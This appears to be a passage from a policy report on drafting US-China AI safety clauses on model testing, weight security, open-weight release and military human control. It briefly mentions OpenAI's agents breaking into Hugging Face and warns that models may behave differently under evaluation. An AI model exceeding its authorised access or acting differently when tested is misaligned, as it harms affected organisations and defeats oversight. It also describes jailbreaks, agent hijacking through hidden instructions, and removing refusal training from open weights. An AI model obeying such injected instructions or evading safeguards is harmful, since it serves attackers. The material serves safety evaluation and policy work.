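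Suppose both teams give the old model the same 100 tasks and exchange scores at the same moment, and the Americans report 40 percent and the Chinese 55. They then compare settings and run the tasks again. If the gap shrinks to two points, the difference came mostly from method, and each side knows how to read the other's reports. If the gap remains, one team may be using a technique it doesn't want to share, and the other will learn that such a technique probably exists. The American and British institutes have tested models jointly since 2024, when they examined OpenAI's o1 before its release, but allies can show each other far more than the US and Chinese governments could.

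### When a safety method also makes models more capable

Some of what testers know would make a rival's models more capable as well as safer. Sheehan would share a technique if it adds much more safety than capability, for example 25 percent more safety and 2 percent more capability. He accepts that testing for an ability can be close to learning how to build it, and he suggests that the two sides share only broader approaches to testing where technical detail is too risky.

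Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese model helps with 8 of every 100 dangerous requests and can do 50 of 100 difficult tasks. After its developer adopts the technique, it helps with 6 and can do 51. If American companies already use the technique, their lead shrinks by one task. In return, the Chinese model gives less help to criminals, including those who would attack American targets. If neither country had the technique before, both gain equally and the lead stays about the same. Bucknall and colleagues treat overall progress and a rival catching up as separate risks, because a government that accepts progress everywhere may still refuse to help its rival.

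But the averages can mislead, because a 2 percent overall gain might include a 20 percent gain in hacking, which would be a bad trade. The two sides also can't apply the rule until they agree on how to measure safety, which is another reason to compare procedures first.

The United States made a trade of this kind in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it could do so because both countries gained from preventing accidents and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Fewer AI safety methods can be shared without revealing sensitive information. Training a model to follow human preferences, for example, can make it more useful as well as safer, whereas a lock does not make a warhead more powerful.

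### What the United States could bring

Testing frontier models before release is voluntary in the United States. CAISI has agreements with major developers to evaluate their models for national-security risks, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the process to the Biden administration. These agreements have given CAISI's staff practical experience that they could describe to a Chinese delegation without discussing any particular model.

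*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, added a second process for models with advanced cyber abilities. It gave several departments 60 days to design a classified benchmark and a voluntary scheme for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or any requirement for approval before release.

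Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that officials had considered a 90-day window. It also argues that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from national-security agencies. That may be true for large companies that want government contracts, but it would still be hard for the United States to promise Beijing that companies will participate, since another company could lawfully refuse.

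The order also limits an exchange because the cyber benchmark is classified. American officials could tell their Chinese counterparts that a threshold exists, but probably not what it is. The Treasury is one of the departments the order put in charge of the scheme, so Bessent's department is involved in both the testing and the talks with China.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to set up four layers of oversight. According to Mascellino, each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor to check them again, and have a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

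The accord had no deadlines until early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have since accepted. Each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An American delegation could therefore explain the system in early 2027 but might have no completed audit to discuss.

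### What China could bring

Chinese companies have less choice. Sheehan describes how, over four years, regulators have built a system of mandatory registration and testing. Experts from industry, universities and government write its technical standards together. The early rules dealt mainly with what AI systems said and how it spread online. Later ones cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, and safeguards for AI agents are beginning to appear. Sheehan thinks China has done this without dramatically slowing innovation, and that Americans could learn from the regulatory system without copying the censorship.

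The CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services for the public in China and exempt companies that only use a model internally. A 2024 technical standard listed 31 risks, mostly concerning content, and required at least 90 percent of a model's sampled answers to pass. The standard gives Chinese officials experience, which Americans largely lack, in running a compulsory test across many companies and keeping the questions up to date. The test provides much less evidence about whether a model could break into a network or help someone make a pathogen.

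For those dangers, an exchange would depend more on China's research institutions. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in early 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. It is a network of bodies such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. It has no regulatory power, so its promises would not bind the CAC, but it could supply the people for a technical discussion.

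The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for risks that a developer should not accept. These cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The laboratory then tested leading models, including American ones, and found that none had crossed a red line. That result predates the large gains in models' hacking ability in 2026, but it shows that Chinese researchers already use thresholds that an American tester would recognise.

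Chinese companies have also made promises. Bucknall and colleagues mention voluntary safety commitments that CAICT released and 17 companies signed in the first round. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, joined American companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that Z.ai reported no results from cyber or safeguard benchmarks when it released the model in June 2026. An exchange could usefully begin by asking what tests Z.ai ran and did not publish.

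Chinese testers also have an advantage in finding any dangerous requests that a model refuses in English but answers in Chinese. American teams are poorly placed to find them all. Bucknall and colleagues see multilingual testing as an area where international cooperation would be particularly helpful.

### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI already tests Chinese models without an agreement, usually after release, because the developers publish the weights. Four of its assessments show how much the choice of method affects the result.

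| Models and date | Design | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Under a common jailbreak, the most secure one answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for American models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the best American models |
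| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and agent security | Never refused to help build an exploit in ten test tasks |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Two cyber tests, run with the UK AI Security Institute | Well behind the best American models at hacking |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

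The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation is the best argument for comparing procedures before exchanging results. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model matched American models about two months old, while CAISI (2026) found that it matched one eight months old. It scored 90 percent on a public science test, close to the 96 percent of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 percent against GPT-5.5's 78 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance, so it did not pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. DeepSeek's figures may also be accurate, because a developer can report correct scores on tests that happen to suit its model.

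Even small test settings can affect scores. For the mathematics questions, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, and found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower without it. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's early July assessment and 24 percent in the joint British-American assessment later that month. If two assessments from the same month and the same agency can differ by that much, a similar gap between an American and a Chinese report should not lead either side to suspect dishonesty.

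A more serious objection to the comparison of safeguards is that CAISI tested the American models with the filters that ordinary users encounter, but ran GLM-5.2 from its published weights on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. A Chinese official could call this unfair. CAISI could reply that a criminal would download the weights too, and could strip out the remaining safeguards. Both would have a point, because the official would be judging the online service and CAISI the published weights. A shared report format should therefore require testers to state which of the two they examined.

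The Kimi K3 test came closest to a test before release. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer, had put the model online on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared in between, on 23 July. In ExploitBench, one of its two tests, the model had to attack 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It never achieved the most serious outcome, being able to run arbitrary code, while the best American models did so in 20 of 41 cases on average.

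In the other test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for an attacker, so the result shows only that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it a way in.

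*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), a report in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, compared Kimi K3's 32.2 percent on ExploitBench with an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. The headline treated the test as a contest in which Kimi K3 was behind, though a low score on a hacking test might be good news for safety. The report is not an official Chinese response, and it is weak evidence of how Moonshot or the CAC took the findings.

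American officials had encouraged this reading a year earlier. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said American AI "dominates". A developer in Hangzhou has little reason to treat such a document as safety advice, even where it contains some. The finding on jailbreaks was useful to anyone who ran a DeepSeek model, and more Chinese engineers might have acted on it if they had received it in a private technical note.

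Beijing cannot test American models as freely as Washington can test Chinese ones, most of which it can already download. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and by July Washington had restricted the later Mythos 5 to approved American users. Beijing would therefore learn things from an exchange of results that it couldn't find out alone. Washington would probably want something else in return, such as an account of the unpublished tests that Chinese developers run before release.

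### Why a shared test does not produce a shared standard

Even if the two countries adopted the simulated network attack and agreed on every score, they could still disagree about what to do with Kimi K3, because the test measures an ability and each government must decide how much risk to accept. An American or Chinese official might say that a model which succeeds once in ten attempts adds little danger when others succeed six or seven times. A more cautious colleague might reply that an attacker can try again. If the true success rate were 10 percent and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Nobody could recall the weights once they were released.

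The two countries disagree more deeply about political content. The first group of risks in China's 2024 standard concerns content that violates "core socialist values". CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The same answer about Taiwan could pass a Chinese test and fail an American one. Bucknall and colleagues suggest false or biased content as a less sensitive subject for joint evaluation, since it need not involve military secrets. That may be true for many pairs of countries, but it would be among the worst places for the US and China to start.

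A better first subject for testing is agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document and an AI agent obeys them. Companies in both countries sell agents, and both sides would like them to resist these attacks. When CAISI tested 31 publicly known attacks, none succeeded against the Chinese model GLM-5.2, so a Chinese model would not obviously do worse in the exercise.

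Because testing is mandatory in China and voluntary in the United States, the choice of verb in the clause matters. If each government promised to "ensure" that developers test their models, Beijing could point to existing rules, while Washington would need new powers or the agreement of every company. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, are not among the six signatories of the September accord. If each government promised only to "encourage" testing, China would be promising less than it already requires. A better clause would have each government report what its own system requires and what companies do voluntarily.

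The two systems also apply at different times. China's tests come before a service opens to the Chinese public, whereas the American order lets officials examine a model before it goes to trusted partners. By either point, the developer may have used the model internally for months. A clause that said only "before release" would not cover that period in either country.

Neither government should treat a passed test as a guarantee. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Chinese officials could raise the same worry about American models, which they can examine less closely. The clause should therefore bar companies from advertising their participation as approval by the other country.

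### Sample wording

Under the clause below, each government would explain its own release limits. The clause sets none itself, in line with MacCarthy and Schonander's advice. Like the clause on incident alerts, it is a political commitment with provisional time limits.

> 1. This clause covers tests of frontier models before their release to the public or to selected customers. It does not limit any model's capabilities or require either government to approve a release.
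>
> 2. Within 60 days, each government will give the other a list of the risks for which public bodies or developers on its territory test such models. The list will show which tests are mandatory, which are voluntary, and whether developers also test models before using them internally. Each government will update its list every six months.
>
> 3. At each session of the dialogue, the two sides will exchange written descriptions of test procedures, starting with ways to isolate a test from outside networks. Neither side needs to disclose current test questions, classified information or techniques that would substantially increase a model's capabilities.
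>
> 4. Each government will describe, in general terms, which test results would lead it or its developers to delay or restrict a release, and who would decide. It may withhold exact thresholds.
>
> 5. Within 60 days of a frontier model's public release, the government of the developer's country will provide any summary of safety tests that it is free to share. The summary will identify the version tested, the tester, the number of attempts, the safeguards in use and the main limits of the test. If the government provides no summary, it will say so.
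>
> 6. Once a year, a team from each country will run the same tests on an open-weight model that has been public for at least twelve months. Each team will use its own computers, and the teams will exchange results at the same time. The first exercise will test whether AI agents resist malicious instructions hidden in documents.
>
> 7. Joint exercises will not cover political content or the design of weapons.
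>
> 8. Neither government will describe a result under this clause as approval of a model, or publish the other's information without its consent. Each remains free to test any model lawfully available to it and to publish its own findings.

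## Writing a clause on keeping dangerous models from non-state actors

In May 2026, Bessent promised a protocol with China and gave it one purpose, to make sure that non-state actors "don't get ahold of these models". The Reuters report by Lawder (2026), *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, describes the aim as keeping such groups from exploiting the models. These two aims would lead to different clauses. A criminal with a paid subscription can exploit a model without holding a copy, so a clause that only protected the weights would not cover this kind of misuse.

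### Mythos and the restrictions that followed

The model behind Bessent's remark was Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system.

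Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders so that they could fix such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The programme, called Glasswing, included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation as partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. It later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that it had no Chinese members. Anthropic also said the new cyber abilities were a reason for the United States and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Beijing could therefore see Glasswing as a safety measure, a way of giving one side's defenders an advantage, or both.

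Washington soon added restrictions of its own. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous questions on cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the government ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added new safeguards, but its limits on Mythos 5 still applied in July. That month CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described officials choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

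Two people familiar with Chinese officials' discussions told Reuters that the officials were deeply worried that Washington might use the Mythos model against Chinese interests. A clause on criminals and terrorists would not address that fear and should not be presented as if it did.

### Three routes to a dangerous model

| Route | What the group gets | Can the developer cut it off later? | Matching commitment |
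|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | A complete copy | No | Security standards, and notice of a theft |
| Downloading an open-weight model | A complete copy, legally | No | A test before release |
| Misusing a hosted service | Answers from the model | Yes, once it notices | Customer screening and abuse monitoring |

### Stolen weights

A security standard for weights would cover who may copy them, how the developer records each access, and how quickly data can leave the machines that store them. Limiting the transfer speed works because the files are large. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. A thief would need about 17 hours to send them out at 100 megabits per second, but about 70 days at one megabit per second, which would give security staff much more time to notice. A speed limit would not stop an employee who could plug in a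 disk drive, so the standard also needs rules for insiders, such as requiring two people to approve any copy.

Both governments already want to protect model weights, so a promise to do so would add little. The Straits Times reports that Chinese officials have discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. The two governments could compare general security standards, but neither would want to show the other exactly how a particular company guards its models.

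Requiring each government to notify the other of a theft would add more, but would be harder to agree on. If a gang stole an American model that could attack hospitals, Chinese hospitals would benefit from a warning. But Chinese intelligence would also learn from it that criminals had a valuable American model, and perhaps that it was for sale. Washington might also suspect that Beijing had arranged the theft. The two governments could promise never to buy stolen weights, but that would be as hard to enforce as a promise never to steal them.

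The notice can leave out most of what a buyer would want to know. A government could warn that criminals may have a model that is good at breaking into a certain kind of system, and recommend defences, without naming the model, the developer or the suspects. Even such a notice would reveal something, so the duty to notify should apply only when a government believes that a non-state group has the weights and could use them to cause serious harm in the other country. The clause would not cover theft by a government.

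### Misuse of a hosted service

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check who is using it and for what. Since October 2026 Anthropic has sorted security professionals into three tiers of access. Those who qualify can use its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI also requires organisations to register before using the models it offers that are best at exploiting software flaws.

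Screening of this kind also corrects a weakness of filters, which can block defenders as well as attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform's staff used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading American models had blocked their requests. If the staff had been vetted and given looser filters, they would not have had that problem.

The June order screened users by nationality, which is a poor guide to whether someone is a criminal, and its attempt to exclude all foreigners also shut out American users. A government may have other reasons to keep a model from a rival country's citizens, but those are a matter for export policy. To screen out criminals, a developer needs to know which organisation is requesting access, what it plans to do with the model and whether its later use matches its stated plan.

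That last check requires monitoring after the account opens. An attacker can split a job into harmless-looking requests or spread it over many accounts, and a customer banned by one company can move to another. The two governments could reduce this problem by exchanging descriptions of new methods of abuse. They should leave out customers' names and conversations, because both countries' intelligence services would want them for other purposes.

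Withholding a model's weights does not by itself stop non-state actors from using it. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August because of the model's hacking ability, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions to the hosted version from $18 a month. Once the weights are public, Z.ai's screening matters much less because an attacker can run the model elsewhere.

### How far open-weight models trail

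Defenders have only months to repair the flaws that a model like Mythos finds before anyone can download its equal. If open-weight models were years behind the best closed ones, defenders could repair most of those flaws in time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months on 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. Six to seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would be October or early November 2026.

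That date is only a rough guide, because progress is uneven. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models trailed the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that this result does not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos's large jump. Across all abilities, Epoch AI measured an average gap of four months in May.

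The size of the gap also depends on the task. By Z.ai's own figures, its open model GLM-5.3 found flaws about as well as Mythos 5, scoring 84.5 percent on CyberGym against 83.8. It was clearly worse at writing attacks that exploit flaws, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78.0.

GLM-5.3 was still capable enough to be dangerous. In October Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. An attacker could work backwards from a fix to the flaw, so publishing even a prompt fix puts users at risk for a short time until they receive it.

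### Why both governments favour openness

The main Chinese companies that release model weights are DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. American companies also release weights, including OpenAI with gpt-oss and Google with Gemma, but they keep their strongest models closed.

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes how Beijing benefits from open models. They bring Chinese companies attention, investors and staff, and may steer foreign users towards Chinese cloud services. They let companies that are short of chips reach users they could not serve from their own computers. They also undercut expensive American services, which is a welcome response to American chip controls.

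In a speech in July Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a final decision. Webster disagrees, because Xi also called for security and controllability, in the second of the speech's four views, and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. Beijing can stop a release, so its officials evidently judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might change their minds, but doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely.

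There are signs of such a change. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be close. According to the Straits Times, China's Commerce Ministry has discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones. In May, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers: basic open-source tools would need only a simple filing, more advanced ones would face a security review, and developers could not publish the most sensitive models or could offer them only inside China. Part of the motive is to keep valuable technology at home. A domestic-only rule would not keep a model from Chinese criminals, and it would fail if one copy leaked.

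In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration said that open models have "geostrategic value" and promised a supportive environment for them. Administration officials also worry about dependence on Chinese open models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that they have considered procurement limits and security warnings to discourage American companies from using these models. As the Chinese government knows, the United States therefore has a commercial interest as well as a safety interest in restricting Chinese open models.

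### Do safeguards survive modification?

The most common safeguard is refusal training, in which a developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests. AISI concludes that someone with the weights can often undo it easily, and that filters, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access.

Some open models have few safeguards to remove. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals just by asking again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. GLM-5.2 appeared more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models, but that is little evidence of how it would behave after someone retrained it.

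Retraining need not be expensive. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper write in The Wire China that researchers with limited computing budgets and varying levels of skill have made open models more capable and adapted them for harmful uses in biology and cybersecurity. Running the largest models is harder. Webster notes that the hardware can cost millions of dollars at full capacity, though a criminal group may be able to rent it. A test before open release should therefore measure what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals.

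### Four ways to treat open release

| Option | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Everyone can use, study and adapt the model | Attackers can too, permanently |
| Delay | Defenders get time to fix flaws | The same weights come out later |
| Removing hazardous knowledge | The rest of the model stays open | Hard to do for hacking, and others may put the knowledge back |
| Release threshold | Keeps the most dangerous weights private | Someone has to set it and refuse a release |

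The case for no limit rests partly on defence. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, as arguing that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned in August that open models with cyber skills close to those of the leading models would significantly speed up threats. OpenAI competes with these models, but the Firefox attacks give his warning some support.

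Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Z.ai also disclosed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is very little time to repair that many. The weights are now public, and the Hugging Face page for *GLM-5.3* shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. Still, delay is the easiest limit to write into an agreement, because a Chinese company has already delayed a release for safety reasons without being required to.

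Removing hazardous knowledge is more promising for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave papers on dangerous pathogens out of the training data and lose little that most users want. Hacking ability is much harder to separate from ordinary programming ability. Anthropic attributes Mythos's hacking skills to its general strength in coding and reasoning. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, but says that its cyber ability grew faster than expected. In either field, someone with the weights could try to train the missing knowledge back in, or give the model documents that contain it.

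Only a release threshold could prevent the release of a dangerous model's weights. It could be set by comparing a new model with the open models that people can already download. If the best of these completes a simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, a new model that succeeds in two out of ten adds little danger, and one that succeeds in seven out of ten adds a lot. But a purely relative rule would let developers get from one to seven through a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last. The threshold therefore also needs a fixed upper limit, and the two governments may not agree on where to set it.

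A minimal agreement could combine a test and a delay now, and leave each government to set its own upper limit. Loke and Casper point out that the test is easy to check, because researchers in either country can download an open model and examine it without trusting the other side. They think this makes open models a good place for cooperation to start. The weakness is that this check happens only after release. Either government could prove that a company in the other country had released a dangerous model, but neither could get the model back.

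### Would the limits fall mainly on China?

If the clause dealt only with open release, the leading American companies could accept a strict rule and give up almost nothing. MacCarthy and Schonander advise against offering China better chips in return for limits on its open models.

American policy makes the problem worse. The White House's August 2026 testing framework leaves out open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. Xinhua told Chinese readers the same day that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go to the government for voluntary testing, and that open models might face review later if their abilities jumped. Until then, Washington would be asking Chinese developers to take a test that it does not ask American developers who publish weights to take.

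The obvious remedy is for Washington to extend its own framework to American open models before it asks for anything. The framework exempts open models because they are usually weaker than the closed ones that worry officials most, but a capability threshold would exempt weaker models from any country anyway.

Covering all three routes in the clause would also divide the work between American and Chinese companies. American companies have the strongest closed models, so they would bear most of the responsibility for securing unreleased weights and providing screening for hosted models. A Chinese negotiator could object that they already do this to protect their business and so would give up nothing. That is largely true, and the test and delay for open releases would still burden Chinese companies more. Beijing might accept this imbalance if it came to see Chinese banks and hospitals as likely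 victims of misuse of the next open model. Otherwise, the two governments could keep the parts on theft and hosted services and leave open release to a later session.

### Sample wording

Like the earlier clauses, this one is a political commitment with provisional time limits. It relies on requests for developers to act, since testing is voluntary in the United States.

> 1. This clause covers access to frontier models by people or groups not acting for a government. It does not limit the models that either country develops, or require either government to let the other's citizens or organisations use a model.
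>
> 2. Within six months, each government will adopt a security standard for the weights of unreleased frontier models and ask developers on its territory to follow it. The standard will cover permission to copy weights, records of access, limits on outgoing data and protection against theft by insiders. Neither government has to disclose how a particular developer protects its models.
>
> 3. If a government has good reason to believe that a non-state group has stolen such weights and could use them to cause serious harm in the other country, it will tell the other government within 72 hours through the contact desks for incident alerts. The notice will describe the likely harm and useful defences, but may leave out the model, the developer, the suspects and the method of theft.
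>
> 4. Each government will ask developers that offer models with advanced cyber or biological abilities to identify customers who receive reduced safeguards, monitor for abuse and cut off customers who cause harm. Every three months, the two governments will exchange descriptions of new methods of abuse, without customers' names or conversations.
>
> 5. Each government will ask every developer on its territory to test a frontier model before publishing its weights. The tester will remove the model's refusals, then measure its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to help make biological or chemical weapons.
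>
> 6. If the test shows that a model is substantially more dangerous than the open-weight models already available, the government will ask the developer to delay publishing the weights for at least 30 days. During the delay, the developer will report any serious software flaws the model has found to the software's makers, whichever country they are in.
>
> 7. Each government will explain, in general terms, which test results would lead it to oppose publication altogether. It will apply the same limit to domestic and foreign models.
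>
> 8. Either government may test any open-weight model after publication and raise the results at the next session of the dialogue.
>
> 9. Paragraphs 5 to 7 will take effect when both governments have confirmed that their own testing arrangements include open-weight models.

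## Writing a clause on human control of military decisions

In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Two years later, by Bessent's account, Trump and Xi made a much wider commitment that humans must be involved when AI takes part in major military action. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the Shenzhen summit, neither side had explained how this would work. A drafter would first need to establish whether both presidents made the commitment, then write a clause that explains how it would work.

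### What each president is on record as accepting

In one interview, quoted by AsiaOne, Bessent gave three versions of the agreement. In the first, humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". In the third, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would require human involvement even when an AI system picks a supply route for a convoy. The third covers only the start of a major operation, so an AI system could then choose every target without a human.

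The first version also differs from the 2024 sentence in who decides. The presidents affirmed that humans control the decision, while in Bessent's wording the AI system makes the decision and a human is involved in it, which could describe someone watching a screen. He was speaking on live television and probably didn't intend the difference, but a drafter who copied his words would include it in the clause.

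China's account of the meeting does not confirm any of the three. Xinhua presents the call for AI to stay under human control as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. The same report does include a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so its writers could mark what both sides had agreed. Xinhua's longer Chinese text adds that Trump wanted closer cooperation on agriculture, energy and "super intelligence", but it does not mention a military pledge either.

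Xi had used similar language at the White House in September, when he said that humanity must keep control of AI technology, according to Xinhua's Chinese account. The November sentence therefore looks like a standing Chinese position, which makes it weak evidence of a new agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) even presented human control as a difference between the leaders, with Xi calling for it while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

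Governments often leave things out of such accounts, and Beijing has not denied Bessent's claim. Xi may have agreed with a remark by Trump that Chinese officials did not regard as a commitment. But the leaders did put other military matters in writing that day. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces a declaration by Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, that promises a three-way dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Russia may have been the reason for that omission, so it isn't conclusive either.

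A drafter can treat the nuclear sentence as agreed and the wider one as an American proposal that Xi may have accepted orally. The obvious first step is to ask Beijing to confirm one version in writing, in Chinese.

### What the words would cover

"Involved" is the loosest of the terms. For any given shot, it covers a general who approved the war plan that morning, an officer who approved the specific target, and a technician who could have stopped the system but was busy with something else. Even approval of each target may provide little control. If an AI system proposes 120 targets an hour and one officer has to approve them all, the officer has 30 seconds for each, which is not long enough to find out whether a building is a barracks or a school.

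"Major" could refer to the size of the force, the damage or the political consequences. One missile fired at a warship is a small operation that might start a war. A cyber operation that shuts down a region's hospitals needs no troops, and if an intelligence agency carried it out, its government could argue that the operation wasn't military.

The United States and China have used very different definitions of "autonomous" weapons. Under the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on such weapons, China described a much narrower class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Their features include having no human intervention at any point in the task and no way to stop the weapon once it has started.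 A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but that an operator can recall is autonomous by the American definition but outside the class that China called unacceptable.

The table compares the 2024 sentence with the widest and narrowest of Bessent's versions.

| Use of AI | 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions" | Launch of a "major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
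| AI recommends a bombing target and an officer approves it | Does not apply | Applies, and the approval probably satisfies it | Does not apply to single targets once a human has launched the campaign |
| A ship's defences shoot down incoming missiles automatically | Does not apply | Applies, and the verdict depends on whether switching the system on counts as involvement | Probably does not apply |
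| A military AI agent attacks the network of a power grid | Does not apply | Applies | Applies only if a cyber operation can be "major" |
| An AI warning system wrongly reports a nuclear attack and a president orders retaliation | Satisfied, because a human decided | Satisfied | Satisfied |

The last row is the most worrying, since a human could stay in control at every step and still start a nuclear war because of a machine's mistake.

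A hypothetical case shows how far two honest readers of such a clause could differ. During a crisis near Taiwan, the captain of an American destroyer receives warning of a drone attack and puts the ship's defences into automatic mode at 09:00. At 09:20 the system shoots down six Chinese drones. It then locates the ship controlling them and, without further human input, fires a missile at it, killing 30 sailors.

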